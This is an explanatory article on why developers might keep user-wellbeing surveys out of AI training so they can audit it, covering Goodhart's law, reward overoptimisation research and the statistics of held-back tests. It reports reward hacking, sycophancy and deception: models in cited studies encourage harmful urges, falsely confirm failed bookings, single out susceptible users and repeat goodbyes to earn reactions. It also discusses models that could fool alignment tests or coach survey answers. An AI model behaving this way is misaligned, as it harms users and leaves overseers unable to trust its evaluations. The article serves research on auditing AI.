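# Keeping user wellbeing measures out of AI training so that they can serve as audits

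## What a held-out wellbeing measure is

A held-out wellbeing measure is a score of how using an AI assistant affects people's lives, which the developer keeps out of the assistant's training so that it can be used to check the effects of that training. The score may come from a survey, a question put to users some weeks after a conversation, or test conversations that a grader marks. Whether a measure is held out depends on how the developer uses it, so one company could use a survey as an audit while another trains on the same survey.

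A developer might train an assistant on the thumbs-up ratings users give its replies. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for assistants that serve long-term wellbeing, describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The assistant answers that the other person is probably just busy. No single reply like this is wrong, and the user could easily press thumbs-up each time. But over weeks, such replies can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation.

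Suppose the developer writes to users four weeks after such conversations, asks whether they regret how they handled things, and never uses the answers in training. Suppose also that from one version of the assistant to the next, the share of replies with a thumbs-up rises from 80 to 86 percent, while the share of users reporting regret rises from 10 to 14 percent. The developer then has reason to think that the new version pleases people more but serves them worse, which the ratings alone would not have shown. If the developer had also rewarded the model for low regret scores, a fall in regret would be hard to interpret, because users might have fewer regrets or the replies might only lead them to report fewer. Not everyone agrees that developers should keep such answers out of training. Anderson and colleagues would use follow-ups first for evaluation and then, where researchers have validated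 them, for training.

### How training works, and where users' ratings enter

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. After each batch, the developer adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the word that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers usually train it further on example conversations.

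Human ratings come next. Raters look at two candidate replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. People cannot rate every reply that a model produces during training, so the developer fits a reward model, a second model that predicts the ratings. It gives each reply a number, r. In the usual formulation the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

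and the developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices that raters made. A lead of one point for A corresponds to a 73 percent chance that the rater prefers it.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the assistant's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model's predictions are least reliable for replies unlike any that people rated.

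A developer can use thumbs-ups from the public to train a reward model, which predicts whether a user would press the button, and then use that prediction as the reward. Any score that changes the weights in this way is a training signal. User feedback can also act through selection, which leaves the weights unchanged. In selection, a company tries two finished versions on different groups of users and ships the one with better numbers. If the four-week survey shapes the model by any route, even indirectly, the measure has a leak.

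Thumbs-up ratings are an attractive signal because they arrive immediately and in large numbers, and each is attached to one reply. Reports of regret come weeks later, from the few people who answer, and nobody can tell which of forty replies caused the regret. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem and argue that training therefore falls back on whatever signal is plentiful and available. They expect this to produce sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts do not justify, and cite OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that the pressure toward it is real.

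### Three families of wellbeing measure

Every wellbeing measure is a proxy, a quantity that stands in for something harder to observe, which psychologists call the construct. Here the construct is the assistant's effect on a person's life, and the three families of measures differ in how directly they measure it.

Self-report scales consist of general questions about how someone's life is going. Many surveys are built around one item: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a blog post from the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues for this item on the grounds that it works similarly across countries and that passing moods have little effect on the answers, because people reflect on their whole life. That stability may be a drawback in an audit, since using a chatbot may also have little effect on the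 answers. Anderson and colleagues recommend two longer instruments, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, for evaluation at the level of a whole study.

Delayed questions tie the measurement to something the user discussed with the assistant. One might read, "Four weeks ago you asked the assistant about a decision. How much do you now regret what you decided?" Another could ask how far the user has got with a goal from that conversation. The assistant influences the answers to such questions more directly than it influences life satisfaction. Anderson and colleagues concede that replies can be sparse and biased, that a question that suits one kind of conversation may not suit another, and that following people up at scale can turn into surveillance. They want the follow-ups to be voluntary and minimal.

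Graded test conversations don't require real users. The developer writes a scenario, a simulated user plays it out over several turns, and a grader, often another language model, marks the assistant's replies against a rubric. For the reassurance case, the simulated user might report that a new partner has cancelled three times and press the assistant to agree that he is just busy. The grader would mark separately whether the assistant treats that explanation as unproven and whether it still engages with the worry. Separate marks follow *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude assistant, issued with a $5 million grant programme. Anthropic wants evaluations to catch both replies that harm users by going along with them and replies that refuse or hedge needlessly. As a rough guide, it suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn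 conversations and 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests, with graders checked against human experts.

These tests are quick, and a developer can rerun them on every version. But they don't measure what happens in real people's lives. A pass is evidence about wellbeing only if the replies that the rubric scores highly do help people. Anthropic also asks evaluators to be explicit about how simulated users may differ from real ones.

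None of the three is inherently held out. For years, Facebook had asked a panel of thousands of people which content they found most meaningful. According to the Partnership on AI post, the company then used such survey answers to train a model that predicted "meaningful interactions", its stand-in for wellbeing, and used the predictions to help rank posts in its News Feed. The post reports finding no public account of how the change affected anyone's wellbeing. Because the survey answers now influenced the ranking, Facebook would have needed a different measure to find out.

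### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People worried about steering by a measure long before there were AI assistants. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to pick the aggregate (a particular definition of the money supply) that had kept the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, recalls this in his first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018). He accepts that the oil shock and the property boom and bust would have disturbed the figures anyway, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had targeted.

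At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart stated the observation as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* traces the first reference to the law to his paper on British monetary management. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, the reprint of that paper, Goodhart (1984) calls the experience of operating the UK's 1971 system "troublesome and at times unhappy".

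Goodhart has since described his law as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, offers a little more evidence. It reports a comparison by Andersen across developed economies, in which the monetary aggregate each country targeted behaved differently from those it did not. *Lawgiver returns*, a 1986 Spectator column, stated the lesson in a way that applies well to audits, saying that a statistic that is reliable while people only observe it will stop being reliable when they use it for control.

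The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on audit in British universities. She was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, as McIntyre (2000) notes. Her version is more general and more absolute than Goodhart's, which says that a relationship between two quantities will *tend* to fail. Goodhart's version gives an auditor something definite to check, which is whether the score still moves with the outcome it once tracked. It also attributes the damage to control, and a developer can read a score without using it to guide development. McIntyre obscures this distinction by comparing the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, on the ground that measuring a system usually disturbs it.

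Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion slightly earlier. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. He wrote that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was meant to track.

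Campbell's examples are of people responding to incentives. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some he had not committed. In Texarkana, private contractors whose fees depended on disadvantaged children's gains in test scores taught the children the answers to items on the final test. In Chicago, by contrast, people trusted the census more than the vote count, although the voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census figures for political decisions. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

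Goodhart's law is about a statistical relationship, which can fail without anybody cheating. Before an assistant is trained on ratings, a thumbs-up may well correlate with useful advice. Training for thumbs-ups then favours replies that earn one, whether or not the advice is useful. Campbell's law is about what happens to institutions. A product team whose bonuses depended on the four-week survey might send it mainly to contented users, which would spoil the indicator, or might drop difficult but valuable features to protect the score, which would spoil the product. The laws overlap somewhat. In his later account, Goodhart adds that authorities with a target want to show they have met it, and may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation to claim success, which is close to what Campbell's law describes.

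### Training, validation and test sets

Machine learning researchers routinely guard against what the Texarkana contractors did by dividing their data into three sets before training. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights. They don't adjust weights on the validation set, but they use it to make choices such as how large a model to use or when to stop training. They leave the test set alone until they have made those choices, then use it to estimate how well the finished model will do on new examples.

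The training set cannot provide that estimate, because a large model can memorise the examples in it. The test set also needs to be separate from the validation set, because picking the model with the best validation score can inflate that score even if nobody trained on the validation questions. Suppose a team compares 20 models that all have a true accuracy of 70 percent, using 400 validation questions. Chance alone gives each score a typical error of about 2.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score around 74 percent on average. A team that reports this score overstates the model's accuracy by about four points, and the model would score about 70 percent on fresh questions.

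*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which is sceptical about AI's prospects, applies Goodhart's law to benchmarks, the public tests that developers use to compare models. A benchmark is valid only while its score tracks the ability it was meant to detect. When test items get into the training data, the score mostly measures how well a model interpolates between cases it was trained on.

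In these terms, thumbs-up ratings correspond to the training set. A working measure, which teams may consult freely or tune against, resembles a validation set when they only look at it, and the four-week survey resembles a test set. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a test set is a further sample of the task the model trained on, such as new photographs with the same labels, while a wellbeing measure usually captures a different quantity from the one in training. The assistant in the opening example could get a perfect score on an ordinary test, earning thumbs-ups from people whose ratings it never trained on, and still leave more of them with regrets.

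Unlike an ordinary test set, a held-out wellbeing measure can expose a badly chosen objective, but it is harder to interpret. If a model scores 95 percent in training and 80 percent on the test set, the 15-point gap indicates how much of its performance fails to carry over to new examples. Subtracting a regret rate of 14 percent from a thumbs-up rate of 86 percent gives no such information. The developer has to look at how regret changes between versions, preferably by giving each version to different users over the same weeks, because regret can also rise for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

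Graded conversations come closest to a true test set, which can be misleading. A developer might generate 2,000 conversations from one set of scenarios, train on half of them with a rubric as the reward, and hold out the other half. The second half would be a sound test of whether the assistant had learned to satisfy the rubric, but it would reveal very little about whether satisfying the rubric benefits users. The developer could truthfully say that it had held those conversations out, but holding out comes in degrees, and this is a weak form of it.

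## How training on a wellbeing score spoils the score

Any wellbeing score is the sum of two parts:

score = benefit + error, or M = G + E.

The benefit, G, is how much better or worse off a reply leaves the user. The error, E, is everything else that moves the score, such as the user's mood on the day of the survey, the wording of the question, or something in the reply that raises people's ratings without helping them. The developer sees only the score, M. Training therefore favours replies with a high M, whether that comes from a high G, a high E, or both.

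### How much of a gain is error

The split depends on how much each part varies. Suppose that, across the replies an assistant might give, benefit has a standard deviation of 3 points and error one of 4. Suppose also that the two are independent and that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around zero. Independent variances add, so the score has a variance of 9 + 16 = 25 and a standard deviation of 5. Among replies with a score of m, the average benefit is then

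m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)) = m × 9/25.

A reply that scores 10 points above the mean benefits users by 3.6 points on average, and the other 6.4 points are error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the general formula and shows that it holds approximately when the error stays within narrow bounds but isn't normally distributed.

Selecting harder increases both the benefit and the error in the winning score. If the developer draws 10 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, that score averages 7.7, of which 2.8 is benefit. With 1,000 replies, the winning score averages 16.2 and the benefit 5.8. Users gain from the extra selection, so optimising the score does no harm in this case. But the average score, which was an accurate estimate of the average benefit before selection, now overstates it almost threefold. A developer who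 knew both variances could correct for this by multiplying the winning score by 0.36. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, describes this as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat.

### Why the largest errors matter most

The correction works because very large errors almost never occur under a normal distribution. Suppose instead that one reply in 1,000 carries an extra 40 points of error, perhaps because it moves users by telling them they were right all along, and they give it top marks. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 100 replies will usually not encounter one of these, and the benefit averages about 4.1 points, slightly less than before. Among 10,000 replies, about ten will carry the extra error, and one of them will score highest. Its score will be around 47, but its benefit will average less than 3. If those replies also left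 users 5 points worse off than ordinary ones, the average benefit would be below zero.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also models the score as the sum of the goal and an error. It finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the error is normally distributed. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A fairly high score still partly reflects benefit, but an extremely high one is almost certainly the result of a huge error and is therefore weak evidence of benefit.

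Optimisation therefore stays harmless as long as selection is light enough, or large errors are rare enough, that the winning replies still win partly because they benefit users. Developers cannot easily predict when this will stop being true, because ordinary data contain few of the replies that matter. In their position paper *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a fixed limit on optimisation. Their premise seems right for a developer who has only the score, but researchers with a second, better measure to compare it against have predicted the breaking point, at least in the laboratory.

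### Four ways for the error to grow

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy breaks its relationship with the goal. These mechanisms often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect calculated above, in which selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. Suppose a developer surveys 200 users of each of several versions of a model and continues training from the version whose users report the fewest regrets. If those 200 users happened to have an uneventful month, part of that version's lead is luck, as it was for the model that scored best of the 20 on the validation set.

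In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Among the replies that people rated, the warmer ones may well have helped more, since a little encouragement can help a user send a job application. A reward model fitted to those ratings may have learned only that warmer is better. Training then produces replies warmer than any that people rated, such as telling a user that a first draft is a masterpiece and that they should quit their job. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes, both of which could apply to extreme flattery: the fitted relationship may have been too simple all along, or the real relationship may change past some threshold.

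Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy, or something connected to it, in a way that doesn't affect the goal. An assistant could end each conversation by listing everything the user has achieved and suggesting they remember it when the survey arrives. The survey answers would become more cheerful without any improvement in users' lives. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of manipulation to a teacher changing the grades. In a less obvious version, the proxy and the goal share a cause. Good advice may lead users both to say thank you and to have fewer regrets, but training an assistant to elicit thanks would break that link, as training for thumbs-ups can.

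Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as the variant closest to Campbell's law. Suppose that only users who opted in receive the four-week survey, and that something in their conversations, such as a longer history with the product, helps identify them. If training rewards low regret from those users and thumbs-ups from the rest, it could produce a model that advises the first group carefully and flatters everyone else. It is debatable whether such a model has goals, but either way the survey would mislead the developer about how the model treats other users.

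Repeating the same survey with new users corrects only for luck in the first sample. If the model has learned to flatter users, coach their answers or treat surveyed users differently, those behaviors will raise the score again. To detect them, the developer needs a different measure that these behaviors don't inflate.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Researchers can seldom observe benefit falling while a score rises, because benefit is hard to measure. In 2022 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem with a synthetic experiment. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and its "gold" score was treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs to serve as proxies. They optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded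 the gold score without using it in the optimisation, so the gold score served as a held-out measure.

They optimised using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks one. They measured how far each method had moved the model from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distribution of replies has not changed and grows as it shifts. For best-of-n, the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

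With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how soon the improvement reverses. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a value of α²/(4β). The table applies the formula to invented coefficients, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, and includes an invented proxy score that rises by one point per unit of d.

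| d | KL divergence | Replies to choose from (n) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 replies gives a worse gold score than choosing from 150, and no better a score than choosing from six. A developer who saw only the proxy column would conclude that choosing from 22,000 was much better than choosing from 150.

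Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted the gold score well up to n = 60,000. The formula describes an average over many prompts, though, and single prompts can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it was a remark about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

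Larger proxies and more training data made the decline milder. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It kept the model from drifting as far but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

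Normally distributed error cannot explain the fall, because the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues mostly blame extremal Goodhart, in which replies drift away from those the proxy was trained on. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart because they considered their models too weak for it. They also acknowledge that the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want. For an assistant trained on thumbs-ups, that gap may well be larger than the one the experiment measures, and a wellbeing survey has such a gap too.

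### What later work confirmed and revised

Some newer methods do without a separate reward model and train the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that these methods degrade in a similar way once the assistant has moved far enough from its starting point. *RePO* (2025), which proposes one such method, uses GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score and finds that curves of the 2022 form fit well.

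*Better Call Reward* (2026) tested a legal-reasoning model against correct answers instead of another model's opinion. The model's proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between training steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. Accuracy showed no initial rise across these early checkpoints, so a developer can't count on a safe period at the start of training. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger held-out set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

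One remedy is to collect new ratings as the assistant changes and retrain the proxy on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, k rounds of this add β × d × log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from eight to sixteen. The 2026 survey also reports that retraining slows the decline but brings smaller gains each time.

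The 2022 experiment did not establish how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on the gain proportional to the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They tested how the limit depends on data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the results closely fit the predicted curve. Under this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40 percent. The rule also implies that a developer with little data should stop optimising sooner, which matters for delayed questions because few users answer them. It has not been tested on human preferences or on a model whose weights change, since Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted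 replies from a fixed model.

A proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons may not show how well it will hold up in training. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two proxies with equal error on such comparisons hold up equally well under optimisation. If that held, developers could use the error as a simple test of whether a proxy is safe to train on. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models on the verdicts of language-model judges, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict while others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the model trained on the quick judge's verdicts reached the higher peak score.

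With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the writer's gold rating peaked at 803 on the Elo scale (a rating computed from wins and losses, as in chess) and fell to 501 by step 460. With a judge that had received no training for the task, the writer's rating was 542 at the same step. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning itself may not be the cause, and a smaller check with a different gold model was inconclusive. Still, showing that a model predicts survey answers accurately does not show that it is safe to use as a reward.

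### Two experiments with users' reactions as the reward

All of these experiments treat the rater as fixed. An assistant talking with a user can also change what the user thinks, and it often has information about who the user is. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the assistant to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, repeating this until the ratings stopped improving.

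The four settings had about 128,000 opening situations in total. In one, users confided an urge, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the assistant for supporting it. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging them. In another, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see. The trained model told them the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In the other two, the model said less about the consequences to users who were unsure about doing something harmful, and agreed with users' political opinions however extreme they were.

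Not all real users would reward such behaviour, so Williams and colleagues reran the first setting with a mixed population. Even when only 2 percent of users responded well to harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and to treat the others properly. Those users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent, which made them easy to recognise, but the researchers report that the result did not depend on this cue.

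Mixing safety data into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking case it stopped the lies, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after training on user feedback. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. A developer who relied on general test conversations would therefore have missed the problem.

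The experiment's main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. It does show that a model will learn to identify them through ordinary training if they exist and the conversation reveals who they are. Tests on larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, gave similar results.

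*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study, provides evidence from real users. The researchers trained on the heart-shaped "love" reactions that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1 percent of replies receive one, but the researchers chose the signal because it was still plentiful enough, was easy to interpret, and correlated with whether new users were still active in their second week. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the chance of a love reaction. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained for love reactions, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the real reaction rate.

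They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, but the weight on predicted love reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | No love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
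| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent rise is statistically solid, but the 9.7 percent rise is barely significant (p = 0.034). Both are small in absolute terms, since the larger one raises the rate from about 0.1 to 0.128 percent of replies.

The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart. The model learned to say goodbye as a way of earning reward. At the highest weight, it sometimes did so turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their tone became more cheerful.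 The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Han and colleagues preferred the weight of 0.1, but found no complete solution.

Unlike the synthetic curves, Meta's result showed real love reactions still rising at the highest weight, so the reward model had not yet stopped tracking them. But love reactions may not reflect anything that matters to users, and the experiment did not measure users' wellbeing. The shorter conversations are also ambiguous. An assistant that ends conversations early might be failing people who need help, or it might be saving some of them time.

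Neither study trained on a validated wellbeing scale such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Williams and colleagues used simulated thumbs ratings and Meta used emoji, so applying their results to such a scale requires further argument. Answers to a wellbeing scale depend mostly on things other than the assistant, which would probably make them harder for a model to manipulate than a heart emoji at the end of a chat, but would also make them a poor reward. In the example at the start of this section, raising the standard deviation of the error from 4 points to 12 would cut the share of any gain in the score that reflects real benefit from 36 percent to about 6 percent.

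## Whether to hold the measure back or train on it

A developer could accept that training on a wellbeing score makes the score less reliable and still train on it, because the improvement in the assistant might outweigh the loss of reliability. Whether this is a good choice depends mainly on how good the developer's assistants would be without such training and how many failed attempts the developer can tolerate.

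### Two uses of the same test

The clearest argument for holding the measure back comes from research on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people intend. In this argument, a developer has a long list of training ideas, most of them bad. A model trained using a randomly chosen idea has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. The developer also has a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail. But a tiny change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would let it pass while remaining misaligned.

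The developer could train against the test by adding a penalty for failing it. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the penalty, so a misaligned model would probably end up with the tiny change that fools the test before it became aligned. This is a guess, though a reasonable one. If it is right, nearly every model would pass, and about 10 percent of those that pass would be aligned, the same share as without the test.

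Alternatively, the developer could leave the test until training is over, throw away any model that fails, and start again with another idea. Out of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. Given the assumptions, this figure is exact, because the developer trained all the models without reference to the test and used it only to choose among them.

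The same reasoning applies to wellbeing if we replace "aligned" with "good for its users". Some training methods might produce an assistant that flatters people who need a frank answer, and a four-week survey about regret might usually reveal this. A developer who discards the versions the survey flags is more likely to end up with a frank assistant. If the developer instead penalises reported regret during training, the assistant may flatter users just as much and also persuade them that everything turned out well.

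Holding the measure back means training several models, however. Only 18 percent pass, so the developer has to train an average of 1/0.18, or about 5.6, for each pass. If it surveys users for four weeks after each version, one version at a time, finding one that passes takes about 22 weeks on average. Testing several versions at once would be faster, but either way real users receive advice from the versions that fail, and 81 out of every 82 of those are bad.

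Developers also use earlier results to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. This kind of selection can make the test less reliable, as with the team that picked the best of 20 models on a validation set. But it does so much more slowly than training, because a few dozen comparisons between finished versions convey far less information about the test than a training run that adjusts the weights after every batch.

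### When training on the test does better

The example assumes that training against the test leaves the share of good models at 10 percent. A critic can reasonably object that the penalty might also make some models better. To compare the two effects, it helps to write Bayes' theorem in terms of odds:

odds that a passing model is good = (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models) × odds that any model is good.

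The ratio in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, measures how well the test separates good models from bad ones. Here it is 90/10 = 9. The starting odds that a model is good are 1 to 9, so a pass raises them to 1 to 1, the 50 percent calculated above. Training on the test usually lowers the likelihood ratio, but it may raise the starting odds. The table shows how much the share of good models would have to rise for a model that passes to be as trustworthy as one that passes a held-back test.

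| Likelihood ratio after training on the test | Share of good models needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 9 (undamaged) | 10% |
| 6 | 14% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 1 (useless) | 50% |

If training on the test makes it useless, the training is worthwhile only if it raises the share of good models from 10 to 50 percent. If the ratio only falls to 3, a rise to 25 percent is enough. Training could conceivably achieve either increase. A developer with a detailed and mostly correct account of good advice would be foolish to keep it out of training just to preserve the test.

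Even if the bad models that fail the test are close to bad models that pass, a good model may be just as close, so that distance alone doesn't settle whether to train on the measure. The effect also depends on the rest of the training. If rewards for thumbs-ups already favour flattery heavily, a small penalty for regret may change almost nothing, in which case it would neither spoil the test nor help the assistant. Timing may matter too. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fool the test, so rewarding a pass could instil the behaviour the test was meant to detect. If that behaviour persists as the model grows more capable, the early training will have done good, even though every later model passes and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

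The overoptimisation experiments give some support to both sides. Moderate optimisation against a proxy raised the gold score, but the legal-reasoning model lost accuracy from the first checkpoints onwards. None of these experiments measured changes in both the share of good models and the likelihood ratio, which a developer would need to know to use the table.

The likelihood ratio can also fall below 1, in which case a pass is evidence against the version that passed. If a developer trains on a survey that asks whether the assistant ever said anything upsetting, 95 percent of flattering versions might pass but only 80 percent of frank ones. A developer who kept only the versions that passed would then do slightly worse than one who ignored the survey.

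The 50 percent figure assumes that the developer can keep discarding models until one passes. If the developer can afford to train only three, and will release the third even if all of them fail, there is a 45 percent chance that one passes and a 23 percent chance that the released model is good. The chance of releasing a good model is 43 percent with ten attempts and 10 percent with only one, since the developer then releases that model whatever the result. If a company will ship its next version regardless, holding the measure back does not improve that version, although the company does learn what it has shipped.

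### Rare successes and shared failures

Holding the measure back helps little if good models are very rare or the test is poor. If 1 percent of models are good, and good models are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a passing model has a 2 percent chance of being good. Using several tests can make up for this if they err independently. If good models are nine times as likely as bad ones to pass each of two such tests, they are 81 times as likely to pass both, and a model that passes both has a 45 percent chance of being good. But wellbeing measures may not err independently, because someone whom an assistant has talked into feeling fine about a bad decision will probably report both low regret and high satisfaction.

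Another objection is that training ideas don't succeed or fail independently, because the same people tend to think of them and the ideas often share assumptions. Perhaps half the time the problem is fairly easy and 20 percent of a developer's ideas work, while the other half of the time it is hard and none do. The average is still 10 percent. But a developer who keeps trying until something passes will eventually get a pass even when none of its ideas work, and the passing model will then be bad. Across both cases, the chance that the passing model is good falls from 50 to 35 percent.

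Each failure before a pass makes it more likely that the whole approach is wrong. Under these assumptions, a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50 percent chance of being good, but one that passes on the eleventh has only a 19 percent chance. A developer who announces that an assistant has passed a held-out wellbeing test should therefore also disclose how many earlier versions failed it.

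It also suggests a better use of repeated attempts than waiting for a lucky pass. The developer can test inexpensive trial versions to find and abandon training methods that tend to fail. In the original example, a method that passes twice has a 90 percent chance of being good, provided the test's errors are independent from one trial to the next. If the method reliably produces assistants that pass the survey without being good, the second pass adds no evidence.

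### The case for training on wellbeing

The main reason to seriously consider training on wellbeing is that a held-out measure helps developers reject bad assistants but doesn't help them produce good ones. If training on approval almost never produces an assistant that serves people well, a developer with an excellent audit will keep discarding versions or, more likely, lose patience and release one that failed.

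Anderson and colleagues think approval is the wrong objective when people seek help with their lives. They cite research in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but their wellbeing didn't improve, and other work in which sycophantic models made users more dependent and reduced their prosocial intentions. They think developers can't solve this through product design alone, because the interface would conflict with what the model had learned in training. They want providers to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that is both optimised and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. They would keep ordinary preference training for tasks such as coding and summarising, where users can judge the result immediately.

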